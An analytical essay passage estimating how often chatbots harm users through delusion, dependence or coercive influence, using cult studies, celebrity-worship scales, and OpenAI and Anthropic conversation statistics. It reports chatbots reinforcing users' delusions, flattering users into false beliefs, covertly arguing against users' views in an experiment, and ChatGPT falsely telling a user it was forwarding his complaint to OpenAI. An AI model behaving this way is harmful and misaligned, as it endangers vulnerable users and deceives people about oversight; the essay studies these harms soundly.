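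The two readings are compatible. Barker's result shows that the workshop did not convert nearly everyone, but it does not rule out a strong effect on a minority, who are the people an estimate of susceptibility is meant to count. But joining does not show that a person has lost their own judgement. Langone accepts in Psychiatric Times that some people join after thinking it over, especially when the group is not manipulative and they have no great emotional need for it, and some of Barker's recruits may have done the same. The share of attendees who came under coercive influence could therefore be from almost none to about 10%, and possibly more if some people who never joined were also affected.

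Later outcomes also don't establish how many people were harmed. Richardson cites studies in which members were less distressed and gave up illegal drugs after joining, while Langone points to considerable distress among people who have left. Leaving could cause some of that distress, because it can mean losing one's friends, home and purpose at once.

The 10% is even harder to apply elsewhere because Barker's subjects had already agreed to give up a weekend, which most people who meet a recruiter never do. If one in 100 people approached on the street agreed to attend, and one in ten of those joined, the rate among everyone approached would be 0.1%. Barker found that converts were disproportionately idealistic, middle-class young people, often looking for religious answers to the world's problems. But some guests were less informed or willing, as members told Galanter that the church had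 used deception to bring in about half of its new American recruits in the early 1970s.

Asking people directly does not identify who is susceptible either. In the YouGov poll, 62% thought the average person was at least somewhat susceptible to recruitment by a cult-like group, but only 17% said this of themselves.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Unlike a cult recruiter, a chatbot has no doctrine to teach and no fellow members to help teach it. Its maker may want users to return, but does not need them to give up their jobs or families. Users can also close the app without having to face a group of disappointed members. These differences suggest that an hour with a chatbot is less coercive than an hour at one of the workshops. But the workshops lasted a weekend, while a chatbot is available every night for months and adapts its replies to the user. Nobody has measured the net effect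 of these differences, so the 10% cannot be adjusted into a rate for chatbot users.

Some of the processes seen in cults may not require a group. Barker describes a woman she calls Amy, who joined a movement through its yoga classes and later took part in an attempted hijacking. Amy came to see the movement's guru as a parent and believed that he spoke to her in dreams, although he almost certainly did not know she existed. If a follower can create so much of a leader's authority in her own mind, users could come to treat a chatbot as an authority even if it never claimed to be one, and some users do address one as their master. But Amy was also isolated, underfed and afraid of punishment, so her case does not show that an imagined bond would have been enough on its own.

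Gradual commitment could also occur with chatbots. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* describes joining as a series of small steps, in which refusing the next demand always seems harder than giving in a little more. People with doubts tend to leave early, so those who remain increasingly agree with one another. Someone might begin by asking a chatbot how to word an email, then ask whether to send it, and months later be unable to answer a friend without its approval. If sceptical users also lose interest early, people who still use a chatbot intensively after six months will be a selected group, like the guests who stayed at Galanter's workshops beyond the second day. A rate of susceptibility measured among these long-term users would be too high for new users.

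### Why persuasion experiments do not fill the gap

Researchers have measured how far chatbots can change opinions, so there is no need to infer this from surveys of cult involvement. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

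*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested slower, hidden influence on 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. This is good evidence that occasional covert argument does not change most users' views much. The study provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for hours a day, because it did not create that kind of relationship.

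Neither experiment shows how many people are open to coercive influence, because both report average effects. Suppose 1,000 people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and the average moves 1 point towards the chatbot's position. Everyone may have moved 1 point, or ten people may have moved 100 points while nobody else moved. Or 100 people may have moved 30 points towards the chatbot's position while another 100 moved 20 points away from it. If nobody moved away, at most 5% of the participants could have moved 20 points or more, but the average sets no such limit when people can move in both directions.

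Knowing how far each person's opinions moved would help if a control group showed how much opinions change on their own. But a good argument can also change opinions a lot, so a large change alone is not a sign of coercion. To detect coercive influence, an experiment would also have to record whether participants stopped consulting other people and whether they could still reject the chatbot's advice when they had reason to.

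## What research on parasocial attachment can supply

Amy's attachment to her guru was one-sided. In a 1956 article about broadcast performers and their audiences, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called such bonds *para-social*. *Praying at the altar of the stars* (Giles and Maltby, 2006) explains that the term refers to relationships with people outside one's own social network. Most such bonds are ordinary, like a viewer's fondness for a newsreader. Psychologists have measured the stronger ones in thousands of fans. Some chatbot users seem just as devoted, which is a reason to consider applying the rates found in fans to them.

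### Measuring attachment to celebrities

Most studies use the Celebrity Attitude Scale, which Lynn McCutcheon and colleagues introduced in 2002. Respondents think of a favourite celebrity and rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The usual version has 23 statements at three levels:

| Level | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment-social | 10 | "My friends and I like to discuss what my favorite celebrity has done" |
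| Intense-personal | 9 | "I consider my favourite celebrity to be my soul mate" |
| Borderline-pathological | 4 | "I often feel compelled to learn the habits of my favorite celebrity" |

A few statements in a longer version of the questionnaire come close to describing a delusion. North, Sheridan and colleagues (2007), in *Attributional style, self-esteem, and celebrity worship*, mention one about a secret code that the fan and the celebrity use to communicate. Others are much milder, such as a borderline-pathological statement that the respondent would consider buying something like a napkin the celebrity had used if given several thousand dollars.

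### How many people score high

The scale has no agreed cut-off, and researchers have usually counted everyone who scores above the midpoint of a level. For the borderline-pathological level, that means at least 13 points out of 20. A person can reach 13 by agreeing with one of the four statements and being neutral about the other three.

| People asked | Intense-personal | Borderline-pathological |
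|---|---|---|
| UK adults, earlier studies | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| 137 UK adults aged 18 to 23 | 8% | 2.5% |
| Five earliest US samples, 2001–2012 (average) | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Five latest US samples, 2021 (average) | 31.9% | 26.6% |

The British figures come from Maltby and Day's *Celebrity worship and incidence of elective cosmetic surgery* (2011). Maltby and Day call the midpoint rule arbitrary and warn that advertising for young adults interested in celebrities or cosmetic surgery biased their rates. The earlier figures probably describe the 372 people in a University of Leicester press release, *Celebrity worshippers are harming their mental health* (2004), which classed just over 22% of them as celebrity worshippers. The two shares in the table and the 15.1% at the entertainment-social level add up to a similar figure, 22.1%.

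McCutcheon and Aruguete (2021), in *Is Celebrity Worship Increasing Over Time?*, collected the American figures from 35 samples of college students and paid online workers. The borderline-pathological share ranged from 0.1% to 46%. The lowest figure is doubtful, because that sample's average score was 3.93 on a set of statements with a minimum score of 4. McCutcheon and Aruguete had no individual scores for most samples, so they estimated the shares from the average and the spread, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. In one sample of 193 people, this method gives 10.0%. Raising the cut-off from 13 to 15 would reduce that share to 2.8%.

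*Prevalence of celebrity worship* (Zsila, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2024) reports the first estimate from a representative sample. Interviewers questioned 2,028 Hungarians aged 18 to 64, of whom 39% named a favourite celebrity. The researchers shortened the scale to seven statements and used a statistical method to sort fans into four groups by their pattern of answers. They chose the cut-off that best identified the group with high scores on every statement. By this cut-off, 4.53% of adults and 8.51% of those aged 18 to 34 had "high-level" admiration. The cut-off identified members of that group with a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 98.9%, but the study had no clinical diagnoses to check it against.

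The same survey also included questions modelled on addiction, such as whether fans had tried and failed to spend less time following the celebrity. Zsila, McCutcheon and colleagues (2026) used these questions in *When fandom becomes a problem* and found "problematic celebrity fanship" in 1.4% of adults and 2.3% of young adults. Changing the questionnaire therefore cut the adult rate by more than two thirds among the same people.

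### A high score is not a diagnosis

A review by Sansone and Sansone (2014) found no study that had systematically examined high scorers for psychiatric disorders. Recruitment methods could also have hidden a link between high scores and these disorders. North and colleagues found volunteers through press releases, then discarded the answers of a few who had obvious mental health problems or were clearly not serious. That made sense for a study of ordinary fans, but it removed some of the people most relevant to an estimate of delusion.

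The names of the levels suggest that mental health worsens from each level to the next, but the evidence for this is mixed. Sansone and Sansone cite a British study that linked the highest level to dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings). In the Leicester study, however, only the intense-personal group had poorer mental health. People in the borderline-pathological group were solitary and antisocial, but their worship did not appear to harm their mental state.

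The clinical extreme is *erotomania*, the delusion that another person, often a famous one, is in love with the patient. When it occurs without another psychotic illness, psychiatrists usually classify it as a form of delusional disorder, which had a lifetime prevalence of 0.18% in the Finnish survey. Even the lowest British figure for borderline-pathological attachment, 1.9%, is about ten times higher, so most fans with this level of attachment cannot have that form of erotomania unless it is far more common in Britain than in Finland.

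### When the other side answers

A celebrity who doesn't know a fan exists cannot encourage the fan's beliefs. A chatbot replies within seconds, may remember what the user said last week, and adapts to the user's style. The bond is not one-sided in the sense Horton and Wohl meant, even if the chatbot feels nothing. Some companies strengthen the impression that the user is talking to a person. Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, note that designers may slow a chatbot's replies so that they seem typed by someone thinking.

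These differences could make celebrity rates too low for chatbot users, since it is easier to love a partner who answers. But the rates could also be too high, because the celebrity scale asks people about a favourite celebrity, while many people use chatbots only for work or homework. Unlike a distant celebrity, a chatbot can also contradict a delusion or suggest calling a friend.

### Scales for attachment to chatbots

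Researchers have begun to measure attachment to chatbots directly. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 36 papers on emotional dependence and related problems. Nineteen reported correlations from data collected at a single point in time. Only one was an observational study that followed people over time, and one was an experiment.

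Many of the questionnaires are adapted from scales for addiction to the internet, smartphones or social media, and others are new. They cover craving, withdrawal and neglect of other activities, and some do not distinguish a person who needs a chatbot for comfort from one who needs it to write reports. Diel and colleagues point out that nobody has checked the scales against clinical assessments. One study they cite classed 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent. OpenAI's estimate, that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, is about 500 times lower, so the two figures can't describe the same condition.

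Dependence on a chatbot may also bring benefits. Diel and colleagues note that users can experience these bonds as positive, and Monteith and colleagues cite work suggesting that chatbots can support socially isolated people. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who described the loss as something like the death of a loved one. Their grief shows that the bond mattered to them, but not that it had harmed them or that they had lost their judgement.

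### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The main experiment was a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

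Participants in the study by Fang and colleagues were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialised less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

Assignment had small effects on dependence. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those assigned to either voice were less dependent on it than those assigned to text, and those given personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own. These comparisons are weaker than they look because assignment also changed how long people talked, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. After adjusting for time, researchers are no longer comparing randomized groups, since people who talk for six minutes by text may differ from people who talk for six minutes by voice. Diel and colleagues, reviewing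 the trial, report no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

The time participants chose to spend with the chatbot was more clearly associated with the outcomes. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting scores. This doesn't establish that longer use caused the differences, because someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might both talk to the chatbot more and feel lonelier by the fourth. Early dependence, which the researchers first measured after a week of use, also strongly predicted dependence at the end of the study.

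The trial included little of the heavy use that matters most for an estimate. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the study, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. The trial also could not have detected a rise in psychosis. At the ordinary rate of 27 first episodes per 100,000 person-years, 981 people would be expected to have about 0.02 first episodes in 28 days. Even if chatbots had multiplied that rate by ten, the most likely number of cases would still have been zero.

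### What heavy users do on their own

The same project also analysed ordinary use of ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or affectionate language. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority did in either group. The survey may have missed many of the people it was meant to describe, because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the website and voice mode was at first available only on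 phones.

The two studies show how comparisons between voice and text can mislead when users choose which to use. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where users were randomly assigned to voice or text, emotional content was most common in text. One team counted conversations and the other counted messages, and the voices in the trial had special instructions. Still, the most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Anyone who took the gap in ordinary use as the effect of voice, and multiplied a risk by three or ten, would probably be attributing to voice a difference that comes from users' reasons for choosing it.

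### Does attachment predict delusion or lost judgement?

Attachment may partly be a sign of existing distress. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents who were surveyed twice. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots at the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. They also cite a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found chatbot use and loneliness linked in both directions, so the adolescent study does not settle whether distress comes first.

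The evidence on delusions is thinner. Of the seven papers on AI psychosis in the same review, six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with simulated users. None measured how many attached people become deluded. The survey by Buck and Maheux provides indirect evidence. Its percentages imply that about 16 AI users at elevated risk of psychosis and about 16 at low risk saw a chatbot as a romantic partner. About half of the romantically attached users were therefore at low risk, and more than nine in ten of the people at elevated risk had no such attachment.

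Some evidence suggests that attachment to a celebrity predicts later behaviour. Maltby and Day asked 137 young adults to choose a celebrity whose body they admired, then contacted them again eight months later. By then 42 had had cosmetic surgery, including minor procedures such as Botox. Scores for intense-personal attachment correlated moderately with surgery (0.32), while scores for borderline-pathological attachment had almost no correlation (0.08). Body image, income, earlier surgery and other factors explained 73% of the variation in who had surgery, and adding the three attachment scores raised this by 5.2 percentage points. Attachment may therefore have had some influence of its own, but people can choose surgery after careful thought, so having surgery is not a measure of lost judgement.

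Research on chatbots has not filled that gap. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers measured both at the end, and trusting a source is different from being unable to reject its advice. Diel and colleagues reviewed 15 papers on people who leave their thinking to chatbots. A few experiments found worse performance on later tasks, but the results for critical thinking were contradictory. Doing worse on a task such as writing an essay is also very different from letting a chatbot decide whom to see.

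Attachment therefore can't serve as the factor *s*, the share of exposed people who are susceptible. Suppose that 4.5% of chatbot users were strongly attached, as in the Hungarian survey of fans, and that attachment tripled their yearly risk of a first psychotic episode from 27 to 81 per 100,000. More than 999 in every 1,000 attached users would still not have a first episode that year. Attached users would account for only about 12% of all first episodes among users, because unattached users far outnumber them. For attached users to account for half, their risk would have to be about 21 times that of other users.

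Attachment is more useful as a marker of exposure and possible risk, because it can identify people who are likely to have long, personal conversations with chatbots. A study that followed attached and unattached users with similar histories and hours of use could measure how much attachment adds to their risk. It would have to measure delusions and loss of independence separately from attachment. If missing a chatbot counted as a symptom, users who were only fond of one would be recorded as harmed.

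## Estimates from chatbot conversations

Attachment questionnaires rely on what users say about themselves. Chatbot companies can search conversations directly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published rates from such searches. OpenAI counted users and messages, while Anthropic counted conversations.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimates how often three kinds of warning sign appear in ChatGPT:

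| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% about 1.2 million. One person can show several signs, so the groups overlap and their percentages can't be added together. Applying 0.07% to the 1.2 billion weekly users of December 2026 gives 840,000, but only if the share has stayed the same through a year of new models and new users. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer figure. In April 2026, Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer, still relied on the October figure.

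OpenAI counted *possible* signs of *emergencies*, but journalists have tended to drop these qualifications. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* wrote that 0.07% of users "show signs of psychosis or mania". The Observer's introduction went further and said that chatbot dependence was reportedly affecting hundreds of thousands of people a week and leading to breakdown and death. OpenAI's figure is at best a rough count of affected people, and it doesn't show whether ChatGPT affected them. All 560,000 could have been ill without ChatGPT, since at the Finnish rate about 24 million of its users would have had a psychotic disorder at some time in their lives.

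It is also unclear which delusions the 0.07% figure includes. OpenAI's guidelines for recognising mental health problems cover both emergencies and milder signs such as isolated delusions, but the figure refers only to emergencies. A user who calmly believes that ChatGPT is conscious and still goes to work might not be included. For emotional attachment, OpenAI looks for signs that a user is attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This is more serious than fondness, but a user who neglects their friends could still be able to reject the chatbot's advice.

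The two columns can be combined to estimate how many flagged messages each flagged user sent. In July 2025 the average user sent about 26 messages a week. If that was still true in October, and OpenAI's message figures cover only what users wrote, the average person flagged for psychosis or mania sent about four flagged messages that week (0.01 / 0.07 × 26 ≈ 3.7). Because the published percentages are rounded, the average could be between two and six. A few people may have sent hundreds of flagged messages and most of the others only one, and a single message is weak evidence of a delusion.

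Some other numbers in OpenAI's post describe ChatGPT's replies rather than its users. The clinicians who worked with the company agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether replies were desirable. OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory replies about mental health fell by 65%, but the number of users affected may not have fallen by the same proportion. The updated model gave satisfactory replies in 92% of a set of test conversations. OpenAI chose those tests to be unusually difficult, so multiplying the remaining 8% by 560,000 would not show how many people received a bad reply.

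### Correcting for classifier error

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its figures because the conversations are so rare. Like a test for a rare disease, its system has to allow some false positives in order to find a useful share of the conversations. OpenAI describes this as a trade-off between *recall* (another name for sensitivity) and *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are correctly flagged. It does not report a value for either in the post.

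Epidemiologists can correct for such errors if they know a test's sensitivity and specificity. The flagged share is made up of true cases that the classifier catches and non-cases that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

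Suppose that a classifier flags 0.07% of users, catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags one non-case in 10,000, which is a specificity of 99.99%. The true share is then 0.0006 / 0.7999, or 0.075%. The table shows what happens with other error rates, all of them invented:

| Specificity | True share at 80% sensitivity | True share at 50% sensitivity | Flagged users who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
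| 99.99% | 0.075% | 0.120% | 86% |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 0.040% | 29% |
| 99.93% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 80% sensitivity, lowering specificity by only 0.06 percentage points reduces the estimate from 600,000 people to none. Sensitivity matters less in this range. Lowering it from 80% to 50% raises the estimate by 60%.

If 0.07% is the share of users that OpenAI's system flagged, the system must wrongly flag no more than about 7 in every 10,000 unaffected users, because a specificity below 99.93% would make the corrected share negative. But OpenAI may already have corrected the figure for errors, in which case applying the formula would correct it twice. Pulitzer Center reports that even members of the council that advises OpenAI on well-being do not know how the company arrived at the number.

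Measuring sensitivity is hard because missed cases are so rare. In the first row of the table, at 80% sensitivity, about one unflagged user in 6,700 is a missed case. To find 100 missed cases by reading at random, reviewers would have to read a week of conversations from about 670,000 unflagged users. Precision is much easier to measure because reviewers need to read only a sample of the flagged conversations. If they confirmed half of the flagged users, at least 0.035% of all users would have shown the signs, however many others the system missed. At 80% sensitivity, the estimate would be 0.035% / 0.8, or about 0.044%.

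Classifier errors can also make heavy users look more ill than they are. Suppose a classifier judges each message separately and wrongly flags one in 100,000. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 26 harmless messages a week has about a 0.03% chance of being flagged in a given week, while someone who sends 1,000 has about a 1% chance. The heavy user would be almost 40 times as likely to be wrongly counted as psychotic.

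Even a perfect classifier can detect only the signs of illness that appear in what users write. The Observer describes a man in a psychiatric facility who asked the chatbot Grok what each of them would expect from the other if they swapped roles. Nothing in that question shows that he was ill. Other users write alarming messages as part of a story. Grok often treated a simulated user's disturbing messages as role-play without checking, and a classifier would also have to separate role-play from real distress using the text alone. OpenAI's figure could therefore be accurate for signs in conversations and still miss most of the users who are ill.

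### From a week to a year

If OpenAI's system flagged the same people every week, the yearly share would also be 0.07%. If it flagged entirely new people each week, the yearly share would be 52 × 0.07%, or about 3.6%. For 800 million people who all use ChatGPT every week, that is a range from 560,000 to 29 million. The position within the range depends on how long people continue to show signs:

yearly share = 52 × weekly share / average number of weeks in which a flagged person is flagged

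The student who thought he could predict the stock market took eight weeks to become severely manic. If every flagged person showed signs for that long, the yearly share would be about 0.46%. This is a guess, but OpenAI could measure the share by counting the distinct accounts its system flags over a year.

A yearly count of flagged users can contain a much higher proportion of false alarms than a weekly count. Suppose that in a given week 0.02% of users are true cases and another 0.05% are false alarms. If each true case lasts eight weeks and the false alarms fall on different people every week, then over a year the true cases add up to 0.13% of users and the false alarms to 2.6%. False alarms would make up 95% of the people flagged over the year, compared with 71% in a single week.

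### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* describes its method in much more detail. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They studied *disempowerment*, in which a user's beliefs become less accurate, or the user's judgements or actions depart from their own values. Transcripts seldom show a user's values, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment.

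A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measured the potential for distorted beliefs ("reality distortion"), distorted value judgements and distorted actions. The other four measured conditions that might increase the risk: vulnerability, attachment, dependence and authority projection (treating the chatbot as a superior authority).

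If a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had become *actualised*, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting following advice. Opus then summarised the behaviour in the conversations, and the researchers used software to group similar summaries. This let them describe common patterns without reading the transcripts.

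| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |

Reality distortion potential is the closest of these scales to delusion, but it mainly rates what the chatbot did. A conversation can be rated severe because Claude confirmed a delusional belief or because it supplied fabricated information. In one example from the grading instructions, the chatbot encourages a user who wants to invest their life savings because the phases of the moon seem to predict the price of Bitcoin. Confident claims about what another person is thinking also count, such as telling a user that an acquaintance "definitely" wants them.

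Outright fabrication was rare among the conversations rated moderate or severe. Most often Claude flattered users by agreeing with what they already believed, and the most common subject was what other people thought or felt. Many of these users may have been mistaken about a relationship without being deluded. But a conversation in which Claude consistently contradicted a deluded user would not be rated severe. The 0.076% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of conversations with deluded users.

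Actualised reality distortion comes closer to measuring an outcome. In these conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, for example that intelligence agencies were watching them, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. Most still held the belief. The researchers consider their actualised rates a lower bound, since people may act on a chatbot's advice and never return to say so. But false positives could make the rates too high, and the researchers had only a handful of positive examples for checking this part of the method.

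### How accurate the ratings are

To check Opus's grades, one person graded 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable agreement on a four-level scale, but one-level errors matter because the published rate counts only severe cases. The sample seems to have contained about 6,000 conversations with moderate reality distortion potential, compared with 1,140 rated severe. If Opus wrongly rated 5% of the moderate conversations as severe, about 300 of the severe ratings, or roughly a quarter, would be errors.

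Fifty conversations are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate as precisely as such a rare outcome requires. Only about 1% of the conversations that passed the first screen received a severe rating for reality distortion potential, so a false-alarm rate of 1% among them could produce the whole 0.076%. Even if Opus had made no false alarms in 50 trials, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. The paper's confidence intervals, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for actualised reality distortion, do not account for false alarms because they reflect only sample size.

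The first screen causes errors in the other direction. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it missed the same proportion of severe cases in the main sample, the 0.076% estimate should be about 0.086%. That correction is much smaller than the possible error from false alarms. The researchers caution against treating their figures as precise.

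### Conversations and users

Anthropic's 0.076% doesn't confirm OpenAI's 0.07%, because it is a share of conversations rather than users. Suppose a million people average ten conversations each in a week, and 0.076% of the ten million conversations, or 7,600, are severe. If each severe conversation comes from a different person, 0.76% of users are involved. If the people involved have 50 severe conversations each, there are only 152 of them, or about 0.015% of users. Someone with a delusion may open a new conversation every hour or continue the same one for weeks, so it isn't clear how many severe conversations per person to assume.

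*Who's in Charge?* also examines each transcript in isolation. A delusion is a fixed belief, and one conversation may not show whether the user still held a belief the next day. It also can't show whether Claude introduced an idea or the user brought it from an earlier conversation. The study can identify exchanges that might do harm, but it can't establish that a delusion began or worsened.

The rates would probably differ on another service. Software development accounted for about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. An app used mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if its chatbot behaved like Claude.

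Chatbots also differ in how they respond to delusions. The Observer describes tests in which the doctoral researcher Luke Nicholls gave five models the same increasingly delusional conversation. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro reinforced the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation went on. The Anthropic researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. That calculation shows how a small percentage adds up, but applying it to Grok would assume that Grok responds to delusions as Claude does.

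### Authority projection and coercive influence

Authority projection is the study's nearest measure of coercive influence. A conversation is severe on this scale if the user explicitly submits to the chatbot or treats it as a sovereign or divine authority. Some of these users called Claude "Master". The pattern was much less common than severe vulnerability. The analysis of the roles that users gave the chatbot covered 539 conversations. If those were all the moderate and severe cases in the sample, the rate was about 0.036%, or one conversation in 2,800.

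Many of the 539 were probably not cases of coercive influence. The most common role was expert or mentor, and people often have good reasons to defer to an expert. In the second most common, users ordered the chatbot to call them "Master", which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Some of the rest involved sexual or creative role-play, where a person can use submissive language without giving up any real decisions.

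Unlike authority projection, the dependence scale also covers whether users have anyone else to turn to. The researchers analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence and estimated that in about a quarter, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. If those 3,850 were all the moderate or severe cases in the sample, about 960 conversations, or 0.064%, combined dependence with isolation. This combination is closer to the definition of coercive influence, but it is unclear whether the chatbot replaced the user's friends or the user lost them first.

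Signs of actual harm were more common in conversations with more authority projection. This association was among the strongest in the study, which suggests that submissive language is worth monitoring. But Opus graded both authority projection and harm from the same transcript, so a user who wrote dramatically may have scored higher on both.

### Comparing rates over time

Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years and led its product safety team in 2021, criticised the company's October figures in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems. Adler pointed out that nobody can tell from a single week's prevalence whether things have improved without earlier figures. He wants AI companies to report regularly on mental health risks,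 as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of harm.

Adler also warns that companies will be more inclined to release material that makes them look good (quoted in Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). Raicu notes that the subtitle of OpenAI's own post announces a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory replies. This is a reason to want the methods as well as the results, because a company that chooses its own definition of an emergency can report fewer emergencies without helping anyone. The Observer reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how it defines or detects AI-associated delusions, and a member of the company's well-being council said that more information would be welcome.

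OpenAI replies that rare events are hard to measure. It expects its estimates to change as it refines its definitions and methods and as its users change, and it says that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. The Rogan–Gladen calculation confirms the difficulty, but a company that changes its classifier can still make comparisons by running the old and new versions on the same conversations and reporting both results. The difficulty also doesn't explain why OpenAI keeps its definitions secret, since Anthropic's researchers published the full instructions they gave to Opus.

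A comparison with early 2025 may be harder. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. The company may therefore have no figure from April 2025, when it released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within days.

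Old conversations could fill part of that gap if companies still have them. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, for nearly a month, to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Counting user complaints would be a poor substitute for such tools, because complaints may not reach the company. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him it was passing the matter on to OpenAI.

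To measure change over time, Anthropic's researchers examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because most Claude conversations are deleted too soon for a long comparison. They graded every month's conversations with the same instructions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the period, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of the rated conversations.

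The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the releases alone cannot explain it. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain it either, because rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. Better models could also have contributed by making fewer ordinary mistakes. If people had less reason to complain about broken code, conversations about their personal lives would have made up a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common.

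## Estimates from clinics, surveys and case reports

A chatbot company can see what users write, but not whether a doctor has diagnosed them with a psychotic disorder. Medical records include diagnoses, and researchers in Tennessee and Denmark have searched them for patients whom chatbots may have harmed. Other estimates come from asking clinicians, the public, or people who might know someone affected.

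### The Vanderbilt record review

Psychiatric News reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had noticed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions and searched the centre's records to find out how common such cases were. The rate there may therefore be higher than at hospitals where clinicians had not noticed a rise.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers searched the patients' progress notes for AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes and discarded accidental matches, which left 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use had worsened the psychosis, which the researchers called "AI psychosis".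 Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for something unrelated, such as finding recipes. The raters agreed 86% of the time, and a third person settled the disagreements.

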